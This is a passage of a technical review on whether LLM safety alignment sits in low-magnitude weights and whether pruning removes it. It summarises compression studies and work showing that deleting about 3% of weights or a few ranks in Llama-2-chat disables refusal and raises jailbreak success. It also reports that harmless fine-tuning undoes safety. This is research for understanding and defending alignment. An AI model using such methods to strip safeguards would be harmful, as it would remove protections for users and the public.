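# Whether alignment is stored in low-magnitude weight directions, and whether pruning an aligned model erases it

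## Weight matrices, singular directions and what pruning removes

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The finished model is often too large for the hardware someone wants to run it on. One way to shrink it is pruning, which removes some of its weights, the learned numbers that turn its input into its output. People who prune a model usually check that it still predicts text well. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Perplexity* that compression research has concentrated on that check and has rarely examined safety systematically.

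People often merge two questions about pruning and alignment. The first is whether the effects of alignment training are stored in the parts of the weights that look least important. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) suggested that fine-tuning, and perhaps alignment with it, relies on the small singular values of the weight matrices, which a compression method would naturally discard. The second is whether pruning weakens a model's alignment at all. It might do so even if alignment isn't stored in any particular place, since removing half of a network's weights tends to hurt most of what the network does. Separating the two questions requires a little linear algebra and a careful definition of "low-magnitude".

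### What a weight matrix does

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network is a stack of near-identical blocks, or layers, and each block changes the vectors mainly by multiplying them by weight matrices. The attention part of a block, which lets words influence one another, has query, key, value and output matrices. The feedforward part has an up-projection, a down-projection and, in some designs, a gate. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model often used in pruning studies, has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which the feedforward part widens to 14,336 and then narrows again. Each up-projection matrix has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 59 million weights.

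Multiplying an input x by a matrix W gives an output y = Wx. Each number in y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and the single weight Wᵢⱼ sets how strongly input number j counts towards output number i. That is the entry-by-entry view of a matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives another view, and it exists for every matrix:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here the vᵢ are input vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, and the uᵢ are output vectors with the same property. The singular values σᵢ are positive numbers in order from largest to smallest. Their count r is the rank of the matrix. What happens to an input is easier to see once x is in the formula:

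Wx = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ

For each i, the matrix multiplies the amount of x that lies along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds that much of uᵢ to the output. Each term is a separate channel from one input direction to one output direction, and σᵢ is its strength. A small singular direction is a channel that is weak compared with the others in the same matrix.

Truncation sets chosen singular values to zero and rebuilds the matrix from the rest. Keeping only the k largest gives a matrix of rank k, and Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no other rank-k matrix is closer to W. Distance can be measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squares of the entry-by-entry differences. The error is then √(σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ²), which depends only on the discarded values.

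The reason is easiest to see if we measure closeness by the largest error on any input of length one. Suppose a competing matrix B has rank k. The vectors v₁ to vₖ₊₁ span k+1 dimensions, so B must send at least one unit vector x in that space to zero. But Wx has length at least σₖ₊₁, so B's error on x is at least σₖ₊₁, and truncation's error never exceeds that on any unit input.

This theorem treats every input direction alike, but a language model's vectors are not spread evenly over all directions. If many of them lie along some vᵢ whose σᵢ is small, deleting that channel can have a much larger effect than its singular value suggests. Some compression methods, such as SVD-LLM, correct for this. *1+1>2* (2025) describes SVD-LLM as rescaling the problem by the data so that each singular value maps directly onto the loss from removing it.

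Truncation saves memory only when it removes many of the singular directions. A rank-k matrix with m rows and n columns can be stored as two thin matrices holding k(m + n) numbers in total, compared with mn for the original. For a square matrix of side 4,096, this saves memory only when k is below 2,048, half of all directions. Staats and colleagues sort the singular values into ten equal groups and zero one group at a time. Removing only the lowest tenth saves no memory and is meant to test what that tenth contributed.

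### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It turns each pretrained matrix W₀ into

W = W₀ + ΔW

where ΔW is the update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the output as W₀x + ΔWx, which makes plain that the update works like a second matrix acting on the same input in parallel. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes W₀ and forces ΔW to be the product of two thin matrices, so the update can have only a handful of singular directions. On GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight and puts no such limit on ΔW.

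Alignment training is a form of fine-tuning, and three methods recur in this literature. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers to prompts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a supervised model, collects human judgments about which of two answers is better, fits a reward model to those judgments, and then trains the language model to earn high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same kind of preference pairs to directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

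Both RLHF and DPO keep the model near its starting point. In RLHF, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old models' answer probabilities limits how far the outputs drift. The penalty contains no term for the size of ΔW or for its position among the singular directions of W₀, so that position has to be measured.

### Four meanings of "low-magnitude"

The claim that alignment lives in the low-magnitude part of the weights can mean at least four different things:

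- Small singular directions of W: the channels of the full weight matrix with the smallest σᵢ.
- The tail of the update: the weakest singular directions of ΔW, taken by itself.
- Small individual weights: single entries Wᵢⱼ close to zero.
- A small update overall: ΔW has a small norm compared with W₀, wherever it points.

Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a matrix with no small weights can still have a weak singular direction, and deleting its smallest weight can make that direction stronger. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0.99) has singular values of about 1.995 and 0.005. The second is small because the two rows are nearly the same. Setting the smallest weight, 0.99, to zero raises the smaller singular value to about 0.62, more than a hundred times what it was.

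A diagonal matrix makes the remaining distinctions visible, because its diagonal entries are its singular values. (This also hides the difference between entries and directions, so the example should not carry that point.) Let W₀ = diag(10, 5, 0.1), and suppose fine-tuning raises the last entry to 0.5:

W = diag(10, 5, 0.1) + diag(0, 0, 0.4) = diag(10, 5, 0.5)

Keeping the top two directions gives diag(10, 5, 0), which is the closest rank-two matrix by the Eckart–Young theorem. The error is only 0.5, against a total norm of about 11.2, but the truncation deletes the whole update along with the 0.1 that was there before. If the behaviour that training added depends on the third channel, it is lost, while the two channels that dominated the pretrained matrix are unchanged.

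Adding the same 0.4 to the first entry instead makes W diag(10.4, 5, 0.1). Truncating W to two directions then gives diag(10.4, 5, 0), which keeps the whole update. The two updates have the same norm, about 3.6% of the norm of W₀, and each has a single singular direction of strength 0.4, so only their position relative to W determines which one survives truncation.

The weak part of the update can also lie outside the small directions of W. With ΔW = diag(0.05, 0, 0.4), the smaller nonzero component of the update lies along the strongest direction of W₀. Truncating W to its top two directions keeps that 0.05 and deletes the 0.4, which is the update's main component.

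Real updates don't have to line up with the singular directions of W₀. Suppose the 0.4 goes into the first row and third column, linking the weakest input direction of W₀ to its strongest output direction. The leading input direction of the sum then tilts slightly toward the third coordinate. Truncation to rank two now keeps almost all of the 0.4, even though it acts on an input that the pretrained matrix had almost suppressed. So knowing that an update overlaps with the small directions on one side of the matrix is not enough to determine what truncation will remove.

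The order of truncation and fine-tuning also matters. If W₀ is truncated to diag(10, 5, 0) first, fine-tuning can still write 0.4 into the empty channel. The same truncation after fine-tuning would remove that update.

Updates that are small overall are common. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the weights of seven released base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in every pair. If the two sets of weights have equal length, the update is at most about 14% of the size of the weights. Altaf applies Weyl's inequality to this case, which shows that no singular value moves by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. A large σᵢ therefore changes little in proportion, while a small one can change several times over, as 0.1 did when it became 0.5. The inequality doesn't guarantee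 such a change, because a small update may lie entirely in the strongest directions.

### What pruning removes

Xu, Gupta and colleagues describe a pruning method by the unit it removes and the saliency score it uses to rank those units. Methods that remove single weights set them to zero and leave the shape of the matrix unchanged. Structured methods remove whole neurons, channels, attention heads or layers, which leaves a smaller network.

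| Kind of pruning | What it removes | What earns a low score | Low-magnitude part it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By weight size | Single weights | A weight close to zero | Small individual weights |
| By weight size times activation | Single weights | A small weight, a weak input, or both | Small individual weights, in part |
| Neurons, channels or heads | Whole rows or columns | Usually weak or steady activations | None directly |
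| Layers | Whole blocks | Little effect on the signal or on the loss | None |
| SVD truncation of W | Singular directions | A small singular value | Small singular directions of W |

Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, is the oldest and simplest pruning method. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) notes that it works for smaller networks but performs poorly on large ones. Wanda, a popular replacement, scores each weight as |Wᵢⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖, the weight's size times the norm of the input it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 on an input of norm 2 scores 2, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. SparseGPT, which is usually tested alongside Wanda, picks the weights whose removal least affects a layer's output and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

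Wanda calculates its input norms from calibration text. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses 300,000 tokens of educational web text for this. A weight that matters mainly for dangerous requests could look unimportant on such text. If Wanda then removes that weight, the choice of calibration text is as much the cause as the weight's size.

Structured pruning has even less to do with low magnitude. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) halve Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. One version drops 16 of the 32 layers. Another keeps every layer but narrows the main vectors from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 and the feedforward part from 14,336 to 9,216. Dropping a layer removes even its largest singular values, along with any changes fine-tuning made there, large or small. At the same pruning ratio, removing smaller units generally preserves more of the model's performance but speeds it up less.

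All the methods in the table work on the sum of the pretrained weights and the update ΔW, rather than on ΔW alone. To cut the tail of the update, someone would also need the pretrained weights to subtract from that sum. Suppose fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.300 to 0.310 and another from 0.001 to 0.011. Both changed by the same amount, but magnitude pruning will probably remove the second and keep the first, because the first was already larger before fine-tuning.

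### Measuring the loss of alignment

Researchers mostly measure alignment by refusal, but refusal of harmful prompts is not enough on its own, because a model that declines every request is safe and useless. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) therefore measured two rates in 21 open-weight models, the share of harmless prompts each model refused and the share of harmful prompts that drew unsafe content. The two were almost unrelated across models (correlation −0.03), so how often a model refuses in general is almost no guide to how it will respond to a harmful request. Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless prompts on one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

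A model can fail to refuse without producing unsafe output. It can answer a hostile question harmlessly, say by disputing its premise, and a badly pruned model can reply with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor dangerous. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) count a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain one of 27 stock phrases. After they fixed a bug that had missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, this test agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 sampled responses. They did not judge whether the responses counted as compliance were harmful. A falling refusal rate on such a test is therefore a reason to read the answers, but does not by itself show that the model has become dangerous.

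Toxicity scores have a worse problem, because they can improve as a model loses the ability to write coherent text. A classifier rates how abusive the model's text is, and it rarely rates incoherent text as abusive. Xu, Gupta and colleagues pruned Llama-2-13B by weight size and saw toxicity drop close to zero at high compression, where they describe the outputs as "not even language". Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, also saw toxicity fall at high pruning ratios and suggest the same possible explanation. Truthfulness is also commonly measured, usually with TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions built around popular misconceptions. A pruned model can do worse on it because it has become less honest or because it has lost the relevant facts.

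Low ability can also look like good behaviour in other tests. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks that require several steps and tools, and counts how many it completes. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) warns that small models often score near zero because they cannot do the tasks. A near-zero score is therefore not evidence that a small model refused.

Showing that pruning removed alignment in particular requires checking what else the model lost. The usual checks are perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. The claim is supported if the pruned model refuses fewer harmful prompts, answers harmless ones as well as before, and gives coherent answers to the harmful prompts it no longer refuses. If arithmetic and tool use also get much worse, general damage is the simpler explanation.

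Dhoka and colleagues show why it matters to compare a pruned model's loss of alignment with its loss of other abilities. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small chat models. The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards. This is a large drop, but the models lost proportionally more of their ability in mathematics and in calling software tools, where they kept at most 7% and 5% of their original scores. Their combined safety score, which averages refusal of unsafe prompts with willingness to answer safe ones, kept 75% to 85% of its original value.

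That figure overstates how much the models retain, because a model that never refuses anything already scores 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the scores before and after pruning, and then taking the ratio, lowers the retained share to between 29% and 64%. This is real damage, but far milder than the collapse in mathematics.

Patel and colleagues pruned 30% of the targeted channels in three chat models, choosing either channels with low scores on a measure combining weight size and activation or channels at random. In all three models, the refusal rate was lower after random pruning than after pruning the low-scoring channels. Evidently, pruning can reduce refusal even when it does not single out low-magnitude parts.

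## 2022 and 2023: two compression studies that disagreed about small singular values

The idea that small singular directions matter grew out of a disagreement between two compression studies, neither of which was studying alignment. Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) found in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* that deleting the weakest directions of a fine-tuned model did far more damage than their size suggested. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that deleting most of the directions in a single matrix, weakest first, could make a language model much more accurate.

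### Fisher-weighted factorization

Hsu and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer usually fine-tuned to classify text rather than to write it. They fine-tuned it on the tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and then truncated every linear layer in its transformer blocks. Keeping only the strongest 33% of directions lowered the average GLUE score from 84.1 to 42.9. The saving was modest, because a 768-by-768 BERT matrix keeps 253 directions at this setting and still needs about two-thirds of its original storage.

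Removing directions with smaller singular values did not always do less damage. The researchers sorted the directions by singular value into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time. Removing the smallest tenth lowered performance by 4.9%, while removing the next-smallest tenth lowered it by 0.1%. By the Eckart–Young theorem, removing the smallest tenth changes the matrix least, so closeness to the original matrix was evidently a poor predictor of performance on the task.

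Their remedy is to count an error in a weight according to how much the task depends on that weight. They measure this dependence by Fisher information, estimated as the average squared gradient of the loss L over the examples d in a dataset D:

Î(wᵢⱼ) = (1/|D|) Σ_d (∂L(d)/∂wᵢⱼ)²

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. If it is near zero on every example, a small change to the weight does little harm. If it is strongly positive on some examples and strongly negative on others, any change will raise the loss on some examples. By the end of training, the gradients roughly cancel on average, so the formula squares them before averaging.

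Ideally, the compressed matrix W′ would minimise the weighted error

Σ Î(wᵢⱼ)(wᵢⱼ − w′ᵢⱼ)²

but a plain SVD can't solve this when every weight has its own importance. Hsu and colleagues therefore give all the weights in a row the same importance, the sum of that row's Fisher values. The problem then has an exact solution: multiply each row by the square root of its importance, truncate the rescaled matrix as usual, and divide each row by the same factor again.

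Weighting rows by importance can change which directions survive truncation. Suppose W = diag(3, 1) and its rows have importance 1 and 16. Plain truncation to one direction keeps the 3 and deletes the 1, which gives a weighted error of 16 × 1² = 16. Deleting the 3 instead would give an error of only 1 × 3² = 9. Rescaling the rows by the square roots of their importance, 1 and 4, gives diag(3, 4), so truncation now keeps the second direction. Undoing the rescaling then gives diag(0, 1).

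In BERT, removing the smallest tenth after this rescaling lowered performance by only 0.2%, compared with 4.9% without it. So the model could lose a tenth of its directions with little damage, but the plain singular values were a poor way to choose which tenth. Weighting helped less at the more severe setting, where the average GLUE score with weighting was 59.4, far below the original 84.1. Further training raised the score to 80.1 after plain truncation and 82.2 after Fisher-weighted truncation, so the smaller model could relearn most of what truncation had destroyed.

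These figures come from models that had already been fine-tuned, so they can't be used to separate what pretraining put into the smallest tenth of the singular values from what fine-tuning added. The fine-tuning also trained BERT to classify sentences rather than to refuse harmful requests.

Later work kept the importance weighting. *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (2022) goes back to a separate importance for every weight. Rescaling rows no longer solves the problem in that case, so the paper searches for the two thin matrices numerically. *Compressing What Matters* (2026) combines neuron importance with a low-rank approximation that also accounts for the layer's input data.

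### Layer-selective rank reduction

Sharma and colleagues called their method layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. The user chooses a type of matrix, a layer, and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. LASER then replaces that one matrix with its truncated version and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, with no further training.

To find the best combination, the group tried many on 20% of each dataset, picked the most accurate, and reported its score on the other 80%. After early tests showed the largest gains in the feed-forward matrices, they mostly limited the search to those. The search is still long. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) counts nine truncation levels for each of two matrices per layer, which makes 504 candidates for a model with 28 layers. Testing the chosen combination on new questions guards against picking one that did well by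 chance, but the reported score is still for the best truncation found for one task rather than a typical one.

The main tests used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT; GPT-J, a text-generating model with 6 billion weights; and the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after LASER.

| Dataset | Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
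| CounterFact | Complete a fact | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| HotPotQA | Answer an open question | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER | Judge a claim true or false | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Bios Gender | Infer gender from a biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Bios Profession | Infer profession from a biography | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
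| TruthfulQA | Judge an answer true or false | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic Reasoning | Judge whether a statement follows | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| WikidataQA | Complete a fact | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |

The average gain was 3.3 points for RoBERTa, 8.2 for GPT-J and 6.2 for Llama 2. Some of the largest gains are hard to interpret because several of these tasks have only two possible answers. On Epistemic Reasoning, RoBERTa and GPT-J both start at 37.1%, as one would expect if each gave the same answer to nearly every question. A model that always gave the other answer would score 62.9%. Llama 2 scores barely above that after truncation, so its improvement may come mostly from switching from one habitual answer to the other. The same could be true of its TruthfulQA score, which rises to 56.2%, the score RoBERTa has both before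 and after truncation.

CounterFact is better evidence because the answer can be any word, so no constant reply would score well. GPT-J's accuracy on it rose from 13.1% to 24.0% in the best setting, which truncated a feed-forward matrix in the last layer to 1% of its rank, or about 40 of 4,096 directions. Truncating several layers by different amounts raised accuracy to 29.2%. GPT-J also became more consistent across paraphrases of a question, and the facts it recovered tended to appear rarely in its training data.

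Truncation also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting the kind of text it was trained on. Its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when the group truncated a feed-forward input matrix, and to 4.9 when they truncated an output matrix. On their *LASER* project page, the researchers report a gain of five to six points for another model, Phi-1.5, but say that nothing guarantees an improvement.

### What the small components contained

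To see what LASER had removed, Sharma and colleagues rebuilt a GPT-J matrix from its small components alone and asked the model questions it had answered correctly only after truncation. It answered with either common words such as "the" and "of" or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They hypothesize that the matrix holds several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic compromise, and that removing the small components would leave the right answer. They describe part of the evidence as anecdotal.

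Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, argue more specifically that feed-forward layers learn which word usually follows another, such as "the" after "in", and that truncation weakens these associations. They gave the prompt "Madrid is located in" to Pythia-1B, a small pretrained model. Truncation lowered the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300.

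Chen and colleagues also built a task with a known habit. They trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences where a trigger symbol was followed half the time by an answer specific to that sequence and half the time by a meaningless symbol that was the same in every sequence. The trained model predicted the meaningless symbol about half the time, matching its training data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the right answer with a probability of about 0.98, because the attention part had learned to find the answer while the feed-forward part had learned the habit of predicting the meaningless symbol.

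Removing a whole layer does not show that the habit is stored in that layer's small singular directions. Results from a version of the model with no feed-forward layers come closer to showing this. In that version, the meaningless symbol occupied a single direction of an attention matrix, and truncation could filter it out when the symbol was rare enough in training.

Another test casts doubt on whether the gains depend on singular directions in particular. Sharma and colleagues set the smallest individual weights in GPT-J's later feed-forward matrices to zero, without any SVD, and saw a similar improvement on CounterFact. Either several kinds of low-magnitude components carry the same habit, or weakening these layers in almost any way helps with this task. They also found that deleting a layer could work better than leaving its matrix intact, though not as well as truncating it, which suggests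 that weakening the layer explains at least part of the improvement.

### No alignment to remove

RoBERTa and GPT-J had only pretraining, with no training to refuse requests or match human preferences, so removal of alignment cannot explain their gains, including GPT-J's, which were the largest on average. Staats and colleagues later raised removal of alignment as an explanation for LASER's results, citing evidence that alignment training can lower performance on some tasks.

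It is less clear whether the Llama 2 model had safety training. Meta released both a pretrained model and a chat model with safety training, and the paper says only that the weights were "provided by Meta". The pretrained model is more likely, since the paper does not mention a chat version. Even if it was the chat model, its gains would not need a separate explanation, because models without alignment training improved in the same way on the same tasks.

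### Later versions of LASER

Sreeram and colleagues, who include Sharma, set out to avoid the long search. For a singular direction with input vector vᵢ and output vector uᵢ, the effect on the loss of changing its strength is

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

where G is the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix. One backward pass through the model therefore gives a score for every direction. They add up the negative scores among the last twenty directions of each matrix and try truncation only where the total is most negative.

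They treat a negative score as a reason to prune, which is odd because under the formula a negative score means that strengthening the direction would lower the loss. The method still often found the same matrix as the full search, so the score may be identifying matrices where the small directions matter to the task, whether strengthening them would raise or lower the loss.

They also split each matrix into blocks of rows and truncated each block separately. With a full search, this raised GPT-J's average gain from 8.2 points to 11.9. But most of the difference comes from Epistemic Reasoning, where the score rose from 38.3% to 62.9%. A switch from one constant answer to the other would produce about the same change. On the other seven datasets, the extra gain averages about 0.6 points.

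The fast version needs only 100 examples and runs 52 times faster than LASER on average. Its mean accuracy is about one point higher than LASER's, but 2.3 points lower when Epistemic Reasoning is excluded. The 2025 results confirm that truncating selected matrices can help GPT-J and RoBERTa, but they improve on the original gains by less than the averages suggest. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER to tensors, which hold several matrices, and repeats the explanation that truncation removes noise.

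### Why the studies could disagree

The two results can both be true of the same network. Hsu and colleagues showed that truncating every layer of a fine-tuned model harms it, while Sharma and colleagues showed that truncating the right layer by the right amount helps on many tasks.

The choice of layer could account for much of the gap. In GPT-J, truncating feed-forward matrices hurt in the early layers and began to help only around layer 20. A method that truncates everything includes the harmful cases, and errors from each layer carry into the next. LASER's selection widens the gap further because it keeps the best of hundreds of candidates, while Hsu and colleagues applied one rule throughout.

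The type of model matters less, because LASER also improved RoBERTa, an encoder like BERT, on seven of the eight datasets. Encoders see the words on both sides of a gap, while decoders such as GPT-J and Llama 2 predict each word from those before it. The truncation was usually milder for RoBERTa, keeping between 40% and 90% of the rank, where GPT-J often kept 1%.

The remaining difference is fine-tuning, which BERT had undergone before truncation and GPT-J and RoBERTa had not. Staats and colleagues later took this to be the explanation, arguing that fine-tuning stores useful information in the directions with small singular values, so removing them afterwards does harm. There may be a simpler explanation. Sreeram and colleagues argue that adapting a model to these tasks mostly means learning the format of the questions and answers. A model fine-tuned to choose between a few labels has already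 learned that format and no longer answers "the", which would leave LASER little to fix. That could explain why truncation stops helping after fine-tuning, but not why removing the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values hurt so much more than removing the next smallest tenth.

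## Early 2024: the first pruning experiments on safety-trained chat models

The compression studies of 2022 and 2023 measured task accuracy but not refusal. In the first three months of 2024, three groups published tests of how pruning affects safety-trained chat models. Their results look contradictory at first, because deleting less than 3% of the weights could stop a model from refusing, while deleting 20% of the attention weights could make a similar model refuse more often.

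### Isolating the weights that refusal depends on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why safety training is easy to undo. Users could get around it with carefully worded prompts, and further fine-tuning could weaken it even when the new examples were harmless. The researchers suspected that refusal depended on a small number of weights that did little else. These weights are hard to find because refusing also takes ordinary language ability. For example, a model has to understand a request for five steps to commit fraud before it can decline it.

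The researchers used the versions of Llama-2-chat with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, which Meta had trained extensively for safety. They scored each weight's importance to two sets of answers, refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to ordinary instructions, and deleted the weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the helpful replies. They call single weights "neurons", which usually means whole rows or columns of weights. They then made the same comparison for directions in a layer's output, which they call ranks.

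The researchers measured safety by giving the pruned models 100 harmful requests and counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases. They tested the models under normal conditions and under two kinds of attack. One appends a string of characters optimised to prevent refusal, and the other samples five answers and succeeds if any of them contains no refusal phrase. They measured utility as average accuracy on six tests of reading, reasoning and common sense.

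Comparing the two sets of scores was essential. When the group deleted the weights with the highest safety scores alone, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six tests fell from 58% to about 35%. That is no better than random guessing, which would give about 37.5%. Removing only the most safety-relevant rank lowered accuracy to 38%. A model this damaged may fail to refuse because it can no longer write coherent text.

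Deleting only the parts that mattered for safety but not for ordinary replies did much less harm. The table shows some of the best settings from the search, with attack success and accuracy as percentages.

| Model | Removed | Normal conditions | Optimised string | Five samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 6 | 97 | 89 | 58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 92 | 97 | 95 | 51 |
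| 7B | Up to 6 of 4,096 ranks | 71 | 97 | 91 | 59 |
| 13B | 0.93% of weights | 16 | 92 | 91 | 60 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 96 | 98 | 92 | 54 |
| 13B | Up to 120 of 5,120 ranks | 91 | 100 | 95 | 52 |

Before pruning, the 7B model refused essentially all the harmful requests under normal conditions. Removing less than 1% of its weights left most of those refusals in place but made the model easy to attack. The effect is clearer in the 13B model, because the optimised attack strings had never worked on it before pruning.

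Wei and colleagues report that the safety-critical regions make up about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks. Both figures are close to the limits they set on the search, which were 3% of weights and, for the 7B model, 100 of 4,096 ranks. The results show that removing this much is enough to weaken safety, but they don't establish the size of the critical part. In the 7B model, removing six ranks per matrix had about the same effect as removing 96.

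The 7B model also lost more utility than the fall in accuracy from 58% to 51% suggests. Only about 20 of the original 58 points were above chance, so the seven-point drop was roughly a third of what the tests could detect. The rank results for the 7B model are cleaner, with no loss of accuracy. In the 13B model, the best rank settings that kept accuracy above 60% left most of the normal refusals intact, with attack success between 32% and 41%.

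### Sparse does not mean low-magnitude

A behaviour is sparse if it depends on few weights, and low-magnitude if the weights it depends on are small. Suppose refusal depends on 3% of the weights. The number of these that magnitude pruning deletes depends on their size. If they are the smallest 3%, pruning at any useful setting will delete all of them. If they are among the largest, it will delete none. If their sizes are typical of the matrix, pruning half the weights by size will delete about half of them.

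Wei and colleagues counted the critical weights but did not report how large they were, and their sizes can't be inferred from the selection method. The method favours large weights because its score rises with a weight's size and with how strongly the model's loss depends on it. But it also excludes weights that matter for ordinary replies, as large weights tend to. The remaining weights could be large, small or typical.

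For the rank results, the researchers applied singular value decomposition to WX, where the columns of X are the inputs that reach a layer while the model is writing its answers. This gives the directions in which the layer's output is strongest on those answers, which may not be the strongest directions of W. The rank results are therefore not evidence about the small singular directions of W.

The decomposition of WX can rank directions differently from the decomposition of W. For example, let W = diag(10, 0.5), and suppose the layer receives two inputs while the model is refusing, (0.1, 0) and (0, 4), which form the columns of X. The outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the decomposition of WX puts the second direction first, with a singular value of 2 against 1, although its singular value in W is twenty times smaller. Inputs of equal size would reverse the order. A rank that matters for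 refusal can therefore be a large or a small singular direction of W, or a mixture of several.

The critical ranks may still tend to lie along weak directions of W. The group isolated them by removing whatever overlapped with the directions that carry most of the output on ordinary replies, and those are more likely to include strong directions of W than weak ones. Checking this would require comparing the removed ranks with the singular values of W. Without that comparison, the experiments show only that refusal can be sparse, which differs from the claim Staats and colleagues made later that year.

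Safety-relevant and utility-relevant weights overlapped less in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, and the same was true of ranks. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate for about half the heads in both models, but deleting the best-scoring heads removed refusal less effectively than deleting isolated weights. Information about harm is available in many places, so finding it in one place doesn't show that refusal depends on that place.

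### Deleting the least relevant weights and freezing the critical ones

Wei and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores. This is closer to a test of the low-magnitude idea, because each score is a product that includes the weight's size, so small weights tend to score low. Even with 55% of its weights gone, the 7B model still refused nearly all harmful requests under normal conditions, and it became slightly harder to attack. Deleting weights at random did much more damage, pushing average accuracy below 50% once a tenth of them were gone.

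Removing the least safety-relevant ranks likewise made the 7B model more resistant to repeated sampling. The group compares this to the finding by Sharma and colleagues that truncation can improve reasoning. The gains were less consistent in the 13B model, which became easier to attack when ranks were removed using one of the two ways of scoring weights. The 7B result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends on small individual weights in general. But refusal could depend on a few small weights with unusually strong inputs or effects, because those would score high and survive. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) later developed the idea of pruning for safety and reported fewer unsafe outputs in several model families.

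If refusal depends on a few weights, freezing them during later fine-tuning might preserve it. The group tested this by fine-tuning the 7B model on harmless instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. With nothing frozen, attack success rose to 53% after ten examples and 94% after a hundred. Freezing about half of all the weights lowered attack success to 34% after ten examples but left it at 94% after a hundred. With two-thirds frozen, it was still 89% after a hundred examples.

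Deleting the critical weights can end refusal, but fine-tuning can end it without changing them. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. A map of the weights a behaviour depends on therefore may not show which weights a later update will change when it removes that behaviour. Wei and colleagues proposed making the critical parts harder to isolate, which *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) later attempted by switching off safety neurons during fine-tuning and restoring them afterwards.

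### Moderate pruning that increased refusal

A month earlier, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) reported in *Pruning for Protection* that ordinary pruning could make a chat model safer. They used Wanda and did not try to find weights related to safety. They pruned 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights in three models with 7 billion weights each: Llama-2-chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. Only Llama-2-chat had been through RLHF.

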